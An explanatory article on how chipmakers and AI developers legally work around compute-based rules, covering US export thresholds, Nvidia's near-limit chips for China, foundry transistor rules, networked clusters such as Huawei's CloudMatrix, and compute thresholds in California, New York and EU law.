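# How firms legally work around compute-based AI rules

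## Compute and chip rules, and what counts as legal avoidance

Compute-based AI rules use an amount of computing power ("compute") to decide whether a firm needs a licence or has a safety duty. Since 2022, the United States has used chip performance to decide which AI processors firms may export to China. Since 2023, governments have also used a model's training compute to decide which developers must report on its risks. Firms can plan around both kinds of rule because the thresholds are published. A chipmaker can design a chip that falls below the threshold, a developer can keep a training run below it, and a company that may not import a chip can rent one in another country.

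Much of this conduct is lawful, but it resembles smuggling and fraud, which are illegal. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what the rules count and who must follow them.

### Why regulators count computing power

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic, used to make a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOPs.

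Lawmakers care about training compute only as a proxy for what a model can do. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities" and states that a model's full range of abilities may be better understood once it is on the market. A duty that applied only after that point would often come too late. The compute figure is available much earlier, because a developer has to book the chips and plan the training run before the model exists.

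California wrote this reasoning into SB 53. The law covers developers once they have begun training and intend to use enough compute to cross the line (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). It also requires the state's Department of Technology, when it proposes new definitions each year, to weigh whether developers can work out before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations does fairly well on all three, and outsiders can at least estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

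The link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, call these laws the bedrock of compute thresholds but also call the thresholds imprecise. Several techniques raise a model's ability while adding little or nothing to its counted training compute. Each makes training compute a less reliable proxy for ability, whatever the developer's reason for using it.

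Another attraction of a high compute threshold is that it spares small companies and universities without anyone having to list them, because few firms can afford to reach it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. The findings at the start of SB 53 give the aim as following the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also state that such companies may one day build dangerous models too, and leave that to later legislation.

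### Export controls and developer laws

Export controls restrict which chips can go to whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It grades chips mainly by total processing performance, which is calculated from a chip's speed and the bit length of the numbers it handles. Exporters need a licence to send chips above set limits to certain destinations, including China and the other arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to. These rules developed around physical shipments of chips, which explains several of their gaps.

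Developer laws impose duties on whoever trains a large enough model, rather than regulating the hardware. The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers above that threshold, which applied until the department set its own technical conditions. Pistillo and Villalobos found that no known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

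The order is no longer in force, but California law still uses its threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same threshold, on 29 September 2024. His veto message questioned whether the state should regulate AI systems based on their cost and computation or on their actual risks. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold. Developers above it must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a parent company cannot avoid these duties by placing the model in a small subsidiary. *California's SB 53* (National Law Review, 2026)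 confirms that the law has applied since 1 January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two numbers. They appear in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the bill that gave the act its present form, which also limits the act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A registration portal for large developers opened in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a dedicated enforcement team the same month. Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*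 (2026) dates to 2027. Federal law could still displace all three, since Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore falls under the presumption in Europe but outside California's definition of a frontier model. In California and New York, the threshold itself decides whether a foundation model meets the definition, whereas in Europe it only creates a presumption. A provider may contest that presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that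 it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission may designate a model that never reached the threshold. Staying below 10^25 in Europe therefore gives a firm less certainty than staying below 10^26 in California.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as those built into regulated products, but did not delay the duties on large models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective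 measures, and fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Avoidance, evasion and arbitrage

Evasion means breaking a rule, for example by smuggling, making a false customs declaration or failing to file a required report. Avoidance means obeying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, and it is lawful. Tax lawyers have long used the same two terms. Regulatory arbitrage overlaps with avoidance and means choosing a place, a corporate form or a technical design because the law treats it more lightly. A Chinese company practices arbitrage if it rents servers in Malaysia because US rules would stop it from importing them. Renting there only because electricity is cheap would not be arbitrage.

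Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct on the blurred border between avoidance and evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sets three conditions for counting a strategy as avoision of the EU AI Act. The strategy must comply with the letter of the law, run contrary to the law's intent in some way, and be economically rational, meaning that it brings the firm a benefit that compliance would not, such as lower costs. Because the first condition keeps the conduct lawful, a strategy that meets all three is avoidance in the ordinary sense, and the conditions also work as a test for avoidance outside Europe.

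Intent is the hardest of the three to apply. Suppose two companies each train a model with half the compute of California's threshold. One is a small laboratory that trails its rivals, and the legislature explicitly said it did not want to burden such firms. The other is a market leader that has matched the world's best models with half the compute. Both comply with the text of SB 53, but only the second avoids rules the legislature meant to apply to it, and the FLOP count can't distinguish the two cases.

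The third condition explains why a firm would go to the trouble. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Heavy fines discourage firms from simply ignoring the law, which gives them a reason to escape the duty while complying with the text. For a developer that spends over $100 million on a training run, €400,000 is negligible, and disclosure, outside scrutiny and delay are probably the greater burden. Fines also vary. New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A fine that small does little by itself to make legal avoidance more attractive than breaking the law.

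### Where the line runs for each kind of firm

The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (April 2026) is the most explicit attempt to separate lawful from unlawful ways around export controls. It divides the ways Chinese firms obtain AI technology into what China can buy and what it must steal. Roughly, the first category is lawful and the second is not, though the committee cautioned that it meant "steal" in a broad strategic sense and that existing law does not clearly cover some of the conduct in that category.

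Not all lawful conduct counts as avoidance. Nvidia's L20 and L2 chips fall just under the US limits and reach China without a licence, so selling them there may count. The company's more powerful H200 reaches China under licences that BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider case by case, subject to volume caps, customer screening and testing in the United States. Sales that the government has examined and approved do not defeat its rule, even if they are unwise. The committee wants Congress to restrict both trades.

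Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, are responsible for knowing who ordered a chip. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made nearly three million chiplets (component dies that go into a larger processor) for the Chinese designer Sophgo. According to the House Select Committee on China, Sophgo ordered them as though they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, which has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. That is evasion, because it relied on deceit. BIS responded in January 2025 with a due diligence rule for foundries, but the rule created a new opening. A Chinese designer that BIS has not yet approved can still use an advanced foundry if its chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The committee warned that a designer could deliberately stay under that count and still obtain a chip that exceeds the export limits on performance. It classed this as stealing,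 although the manoeuvre requires no false statement to anyone.

Cloud operators own chips and sell time on them, so the customer never takes possession. In April 2026 the committee said that no restrictions on such access existed, and it cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were using data centres in Southeast Asia to reach Nvidia chips they could not import. Before a November 2026 US rule on remote access changed this, an operator in Malaysia could lawfully rent a Chinese customer time on a processor that it could not lawfully ship to that customer.

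Companies that want the hardware itself face the Entity List and the destination rules. Some have bought through unlisted affiliates, which is legal where the rules cover only the named company. Others have lied, as in a case the committee recounts in which warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as "adapters". US prosecutors valued the exports and attempted exports at at least $160 million, and one defendant pleaded guilty.

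Model developers can lawfully avoid the laws that apply to them by keeping their training compute count low or keeping the model outside a law's scope. There is much less evidence of this than of export-control avoidance. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the AI Act has been documented so far, and they argue mostly from precedents in other fields, whereas the export-control cases involve named chips and buyers. Whether distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is lawful depends on how it is done. A developer that distils its own large model into a small one breaks no rule. In the committee's example, the alleged fraud was in how the outputs were obtained. According to Anthropic, three Chinese laboratories used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 16 million exchanges from its models.

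Firms can do all of this without bad faith, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they intend to avoid a rule. Fine-tuning, which is further training on specially chosen data, can improve a model's abilities with a modest amount of compute, but Pistillo and Villalobos point out that most frontier models are fine-tuned anyway to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Chinese laboratories have favoured compute-efficient models partly because they are short of chips. The precedents are ambiguous too. Yew and colleagues cite seed producers who, after the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar plants that the rules did not cover, but breeders had been irradiating seeds for decades before those rules existed. Motive is easier to infer when a firm already sells a product above a new limit and then releases a version altered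 just enough to fall below it.

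## Chips designed to fall just below export limits

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI processors, twice responded to a new US export limit by modifying an existing chip to fall just below it. Both times, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later extended its controls to the modified chip. This is the best-documented case of avoidance in AI regulation because Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications, which anyone can check against the rule.

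### The interconnect test of 2022

Under the rule that BIS issued in October 2022, an advanced chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of two conditions. First, its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was processing, had to be at least 4,800. Second, it had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips over its interconnect, the links that carry data between chips working on the same task.

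The second condition was included because developers train a large model by splitting the work across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results continually. A chip with slow links to other chips is less useful for this, however fast it calculates by itself.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI processor, only just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 on the arithmetic measure and links of 600 gigabytes a second. In November 2022 the company introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, a version of the newer and much faster H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Both chips kept their full speed at the kinds of arithmetic that AI uses. The rule also covered chips that someone could program to exceed the limit, so a software setting that buyers could reverse would not have been enough. Nvidia said the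 A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

The export limit covered only chips that met both of two conditions, so a chipmaker could avoid it by failing either one, and would choose whichever change hurt its customers less. Slower links between chips did little harm to buyers who used a handful at a time, and engineers running large clusters could reorganise the work so that less data had to move between chips.

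### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS replaced the test in October 2023. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the new rules at the time as an effort to close loopholes in those of the year before, with further updates expected at least annually. The interconnect condition disappeared, so slowing the links no longer helped. The arithmetic measure stayed, under the name total processing performance (TPP):

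TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second. Each operation is a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula multiplies by two. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels the difference, so a firm gains little by quoting its speed in a different number format. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. The rule also uses "dense" speed, which excludes the gain some chips get from skipping zeros. Nvidia's headline figures often include that gain, which doubles them.

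The H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, and the A800 had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so both now needed a licence.

If BIS had limited only TPP, a firm could have divided one large processor into four small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and sold them as a set. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. Dividing a chip into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so the density stays the same. To lower the density, a designer has to use more silicon for the same performance, which is expensive.

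The two measures together created two tiers for data-centre chips. The stricter tier covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered other chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship lower-tier chips to China after notifying BIS and giving it time to object.

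Within weeks, reports described three new Nvidia chips for China: the H20, the L20 and the L2. The H20 performs 74 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its performance density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Silicon (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Line it stays under |
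|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | none |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | 864 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | 300 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 falls below the lower tier by 1.3 percent, the L20 by 1.8 percent and the L2 by 3.5 percent. Each chip is just under a different threshold, and the margins are too small to be an accident. None of the three needed a licence or even a notification.

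The density rule forced Nvidia to use a full-sized piece of its best silicon for the H20, which has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance. A Chinese laboratory would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on that measure. Nvidia had made no comparable sacrifice with the A800 and H800.

### What the metric left out

Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside an AI processor, compared with 80 gigabytes on the standard H100, and it could read that memory faster. Because the rules no longer included an interconnect condition, Nvidia also gave the H20 the full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes a second, which it had reduced on the H800.

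Memory matters most when a trained model is answering users. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. An H20 reads 4,000, so it can produce at most about 57. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the H20 would perform about 8 trillion operations a second, out of the 296 trillion it can perform on 8-bit numbers. Almost all of the capacity that the export rule measured would be idle, and an even larger share of the H100's capacity would be.

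But operators usually serve many users at once, and the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. On the same simplified assumptions, the H20 stays faster until about 44 users share the chip, after which the H100's greater computing power puts it ahead. Long conversations raise that number, because the chip also has to read each user's stored context for every token. The context also takes up memory, and with a 70-gigabyte model loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for it and the H20 has 26.

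The H20 was poorly suited to the first, long stage of training, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, but it was good for running models. That distinction has become less reassuring over time because developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the graded results. Much of that work is the same token-by-token generation involved in running a model.

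BIS regulated memory sold on its own before it regulated memory inside a processor. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) lists three sets of chip rules from December 2024 and January 2025. The first restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China but exempted memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function was processing. Chinese firms could therefore still get HBM by buying H20s, though they could not freely buy it separately.

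In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government now required a licence for exports to China of the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and commitments it could no longer use. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, without first rewriting the published thresholds. It can send such a letter within days, whereas the 2023 revision took a year, but other firms cannot look up the limit in a public rule.

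Nvidia nevertheless kept redesigning chips for China. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company was preparing the RTX6000D, with ordinary graphics memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under a reported new limit of 1,400. By then the US government had reversed its position on the H20 and agreed to license its export in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue.

### The January 2026 rule on the H200

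The H200, which is not a near-limit chip, matches the H100's arithmetic performance, with a TPP of about 15,800, and has faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is a fast variety of it.

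Unlike with the earlier limits, a chip below these still needs a licence, which BIS can refuse. The limits also appear to be based on existing products. The rule's other example is AMD's MI325X, whose published speed gives a TPP of about 20,900.

Memory bandwidth now has a ceiling, which covers memory inside and outside the chip's package, so moving memory elsewhere on the board does not lower the figure. However, memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect does not count if the applicant includes that traffic in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which the applicant must report but which has no ceiling. A future design could in principle use this exception to shift memory traffic into the category that has no ceiling. No one has documented an attempt, and an official reviewing the application could see the reported figure.

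The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The rule's introduction states the cap in terms of product shipments, while the binding text uses total TPP, but the two are equivalent if every unit has the same performance. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States, so a product with years of American sales begins with a large allowance. A chip made only for China, such as the H20, could not have qualified because it would have had no American sales. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The amended regulations do not repeat that condition, but the cap has much the same effect.

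Every shipment must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale. It picks a sample from each batch and confirms that TPP, memory capacity and both kinds of bandwidth are no higher than the application stated. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them, and that the buyer will screen anyone using the chips remotely.

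The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Alibaba might therefore get a licence for chips for its data centres in Hangzhou, but an application to supply the same chips to Alibaba in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

Nvidia's H200 chips reached China slowly, in large part because of Beijing. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible even though more buyers held licences. The first substantial deliveries came in August, under import permits that China granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

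Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to send more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. The arrangement added a 25 percent tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China.

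AsiaOne also carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, the revenue would work out to only $4,000 per chip, when an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time or the reported stockpile is too high.

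### Transistor counts at the foundry

A Chinese company that cannot buy a controlled chip may try to design its own and have a foreign foundry make it. The foundry then has to judge whether export limits cover a chip it did not design. In the Sophgo affair, TSMC made chiplets that ended up in Huawei processors, which showed how easily a customer could mislead a foundry. The House Select Committee on China reports that TSMC has since faced a potential $1 billion penalty and is still dealing with disputes over how to classify other Chinese AI chips, such as Enflame's S60.

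In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging firms had to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process was a restricted data-centre processor. This presumption is very broad, since phone and car chips use the same processes. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the extra attestations apply to all logic chips made on these processes, whether or not they are controlled.

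The rule therefore gave firms three ways to overcome the presumption. They could do so if the chip's designer had approved or authorised status with the US government, or if either the foundry or a packaging company on an approved list packaged the chip and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, this limit rises over time. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

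A foundry can work out a chip's transistor count without relying on the customer's honesty, whereas performance is harder to establish from outside. The rule lets the foundry multiply the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, both of which it knows.

Transistor count is only a loose guide to performance, which is why the House Select Committee on China objected to the exceptions for chips with few transistors or no HBM. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or roughly 200 per billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, and one with 40 billion would reach 7,900. Both figures are above 4,800, the level at which BIS requires a licence regardless of density. This is a rule of thumb, because a chip without HBM would be far less useful for large models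 and not every designer can match Nvidia, but the arithmetic supports the committee's concern. The committee asked Congress to direct BIS to abolish the exceptions and vet designers faster.

In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of exits open to certain chip designers. The change was part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Which exits remain depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

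The fullest account of the change is a Korean trade press article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). According to the article, designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern can no longer use either route that relies on a transistor count, and neither can designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. They can use only the first route and must obtain approved or authorised status. The change is aimed, according to the article, at Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

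The burden falls partly on firms with no connection to China. Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the count-based routes, and six of the 24 packaging companies on the approved list are Korean, including Samsung. A genuine start-up in Singapore now has to wait for BIS approval. BIS (2026) had already extended the deadline for designers to apply to 31 December 2026. The effect on these firms will depend largely on how quickly the agency can process applications, which the committee had already found too slow.

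A designer outside the listed countries, with no parent company in one of them, can still have a chip made if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A Chinese buyer would have to deal with such a firm at arm's length or hide that it controls the firm, which would be evasion.

### Whether near-limit chips defeat the rule

The committee counts the L20 and L2 as one of two lawful paths by which China still gets advanced computing power, although it concedes that sales of both chips have been relatively limited. It objects to a fixed line between permitted and prohibited chips because such a line leaves room for workarounds just below it. It would rather have Congress require a licence for advanced AI chips generally and tie export limits to what China can make for itself at scale.

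The opposing view is that by publishing a threshold, BIS commits to allowing sales of chips below it. BIS could have banned AI processors for China outright, but it set a threshold, which defines what companies may sell as well as what they may not. The 2023 rule strengthens this argument, because BIS had by then seen the A800 and H800 and knew that Nvidia would design chips to fall just below the limit. It responded with a notification tier for chips just below the main restriction, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, so that it could monitor that part of the market without closing it. On this reading, BIS had considered the chips below the notification tier and decided to leave them unrestricted.

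In early December 2023, Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary responsible for that year's rule, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular cutoff in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would put export controls on it the next day. But within about ten days she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful ones.

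The case against the A800 and H800 is strong. The government wanted to keep China from assembling large AI machines, and Nvidia changed only the feature that would exempt its best processors from the licence requirement, leaving their arithmetic performance intact. The H20 is harder to condemn. Nvidia cut arithmetic performance, which BIS had chosen to measure, by 85 percent and kept the memory and links, which BIS had chosen not to measure. The H20 was largely consistent with the government's aim if that aim in 2023 was to slow the training of new models. If the government wanted to limit China's use of AI in general, BIS measured the wrong thing, and Nvidia can hardly take all of the blame for following the rule.

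## Networking many weaker chips into one large machine

Until April 2025, a Chinese laboratory that could not import an H100 could import seven H20s instead. US rules limited the performance of each chip, but not how many chips one buyer could own or connect. Large AI companies all link thousands of chips, and a buyer of weaker chips could do the same with more hardware and at greater cost. The extra cost depends on what the cluster is used for.

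### The throughput of a cluster

Three numbers determine how much work a cluster does:

Useful throughput = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of time chips spend on useful calculation instead of waiting for data or recovering from faults. It is usually around 40 percent in large training runs.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster of 10,000 running at 40 percent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. An H20 can perform 148 trillion. Matching the H100 cluster therefore takes about 66,900 H20s at the same utilisation, or 89,200 if the larger cluster reaches only 30 percent.

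| What limits the work | H20s needed to match 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, both clusters at 40% utilisation | 66,900 |
| Arithmetic, H20s at 30% utilisation | 89,200 |
| Speed of reading memory | 8,400 |
| Amount of memory | 8,300 |

The last two rows apply to running models more than to training them. A company serving a few users at a time would need fewer H20s than H100s.

Interconnect speed strongly affects utilisation, and splitting the work among more chips usually adds traffic. The H20's links are as fast as the H100's while its arithmetic takes nearly seven times as long, so it would spend a smaller share of its time waiting for data if both clusters divided the work in the same way. But traffic between servers runs over a slower network than traffic inside them, and 66,900 chips need a much bigger network than 10,000.

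The H20 cluster would also cost more to power. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the H20 at 400, so the chips alone would draw 7 megawatts in the H100 cluster and about 27 in the H20 cluster. None of this would stop a company that has the electricity and can get the chips.

### DeepSeek and the slowed links of the H800

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

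V3's design made those links especially important. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having 671 billion parameters but using only 37 billion for any one token, choosing eight experts out of 256. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the experts sit on different chips, so every token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

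According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, communication between servers would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the communication software to hide most of that delay. They limited each token to experts on at most four servers, sent its data to each server once over the slower network, and passed it on inside the server over faster links. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores for moving data, and scheduled the work so that a chip could calculate on one batch while data from another was in transit.

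Working around the slowed links used engineering time and about 15 percent of each chip's cores, but DeepSeek still trained a competitive model. The company later overlapped calculation and communication in the same way to serve V3 and its successor R1, spreading the model over 144 H800s to generate answers. Nvidia may have learned from this work. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) relays an account by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek and that its engineers suggested changes to chip design to relieve a data-transfer bottleneck.

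### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei combined weaker chips with very fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C processors so that they behave like one computer, which Huawei calls a supernode. Nvidia's equivalent at the time was the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors.

Each Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but Huawei used more than five times as many chips. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the system's total at 300 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* puts Nvidia's NVL72 rack at 180 quadrillion. The Huawei system also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but it draws 4.1 times the power, or about 2.5 times as much for each operation. An NVL72 draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so CloudMatrix would draw a little over half a megawatt.

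Huawei had to spread the machine over 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for the switches that connect them. Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals that far, so Huawei used 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, report that bandwidth between servers is within 3 percent of bandwidth inside them. They also report that each Ascend generated 1,943 tokens a second when running DeepSeek-R1, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek had reported for each of its H800s. The first figure comes from a test and the second from a live service, so at most they suggest that the two chips run the model at roughly the same speed.

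CloudMatrix shows what networking can achieve, but Huawei did not build it by staying under the US performance limit. The 910C has a total processing performance of about 12,500, far above the 4,800 at which an exporter needs a licence. That limit applies to chips sold to China, and Huawei designs its own. Huawei's main obstacles are the Entity List and the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also did not obtain all the parts lawfully. According to Patel and colleagues, every 910B and 910C that the US government and outside analysts had examined contained silicon from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through Sophgo.

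### The Ascend 950 generation

In September 2025 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, presented much larger successors. He acknowledged that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time and offered supernodes as the answer. Huawei has since shown smaller systems than the ones he announced.

| Machine | Chips | Total speed, 8-bit numbers (quadrillion operations a second) |
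|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, full size in the 2025 plan | 8,192 | 8,000 |
| Atlas 950, as exhibited in July 2026 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Ascend 960 supernode, full size in the 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30,000 |
| Ascend 960 supernode, as unveiled in September 2026 | 4,096 | 8,000 |

The 2025 figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The exhibited Atlas 950 can still expand to 8,192 chips, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C generation by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier, and that customers had begun using the 950 version commercially. Other Chinese manufacturers have followed. *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (China Daily, 2026) described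 supernodes from almost every major vendor at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, along with a domestically made cluster of 100,000 processors.

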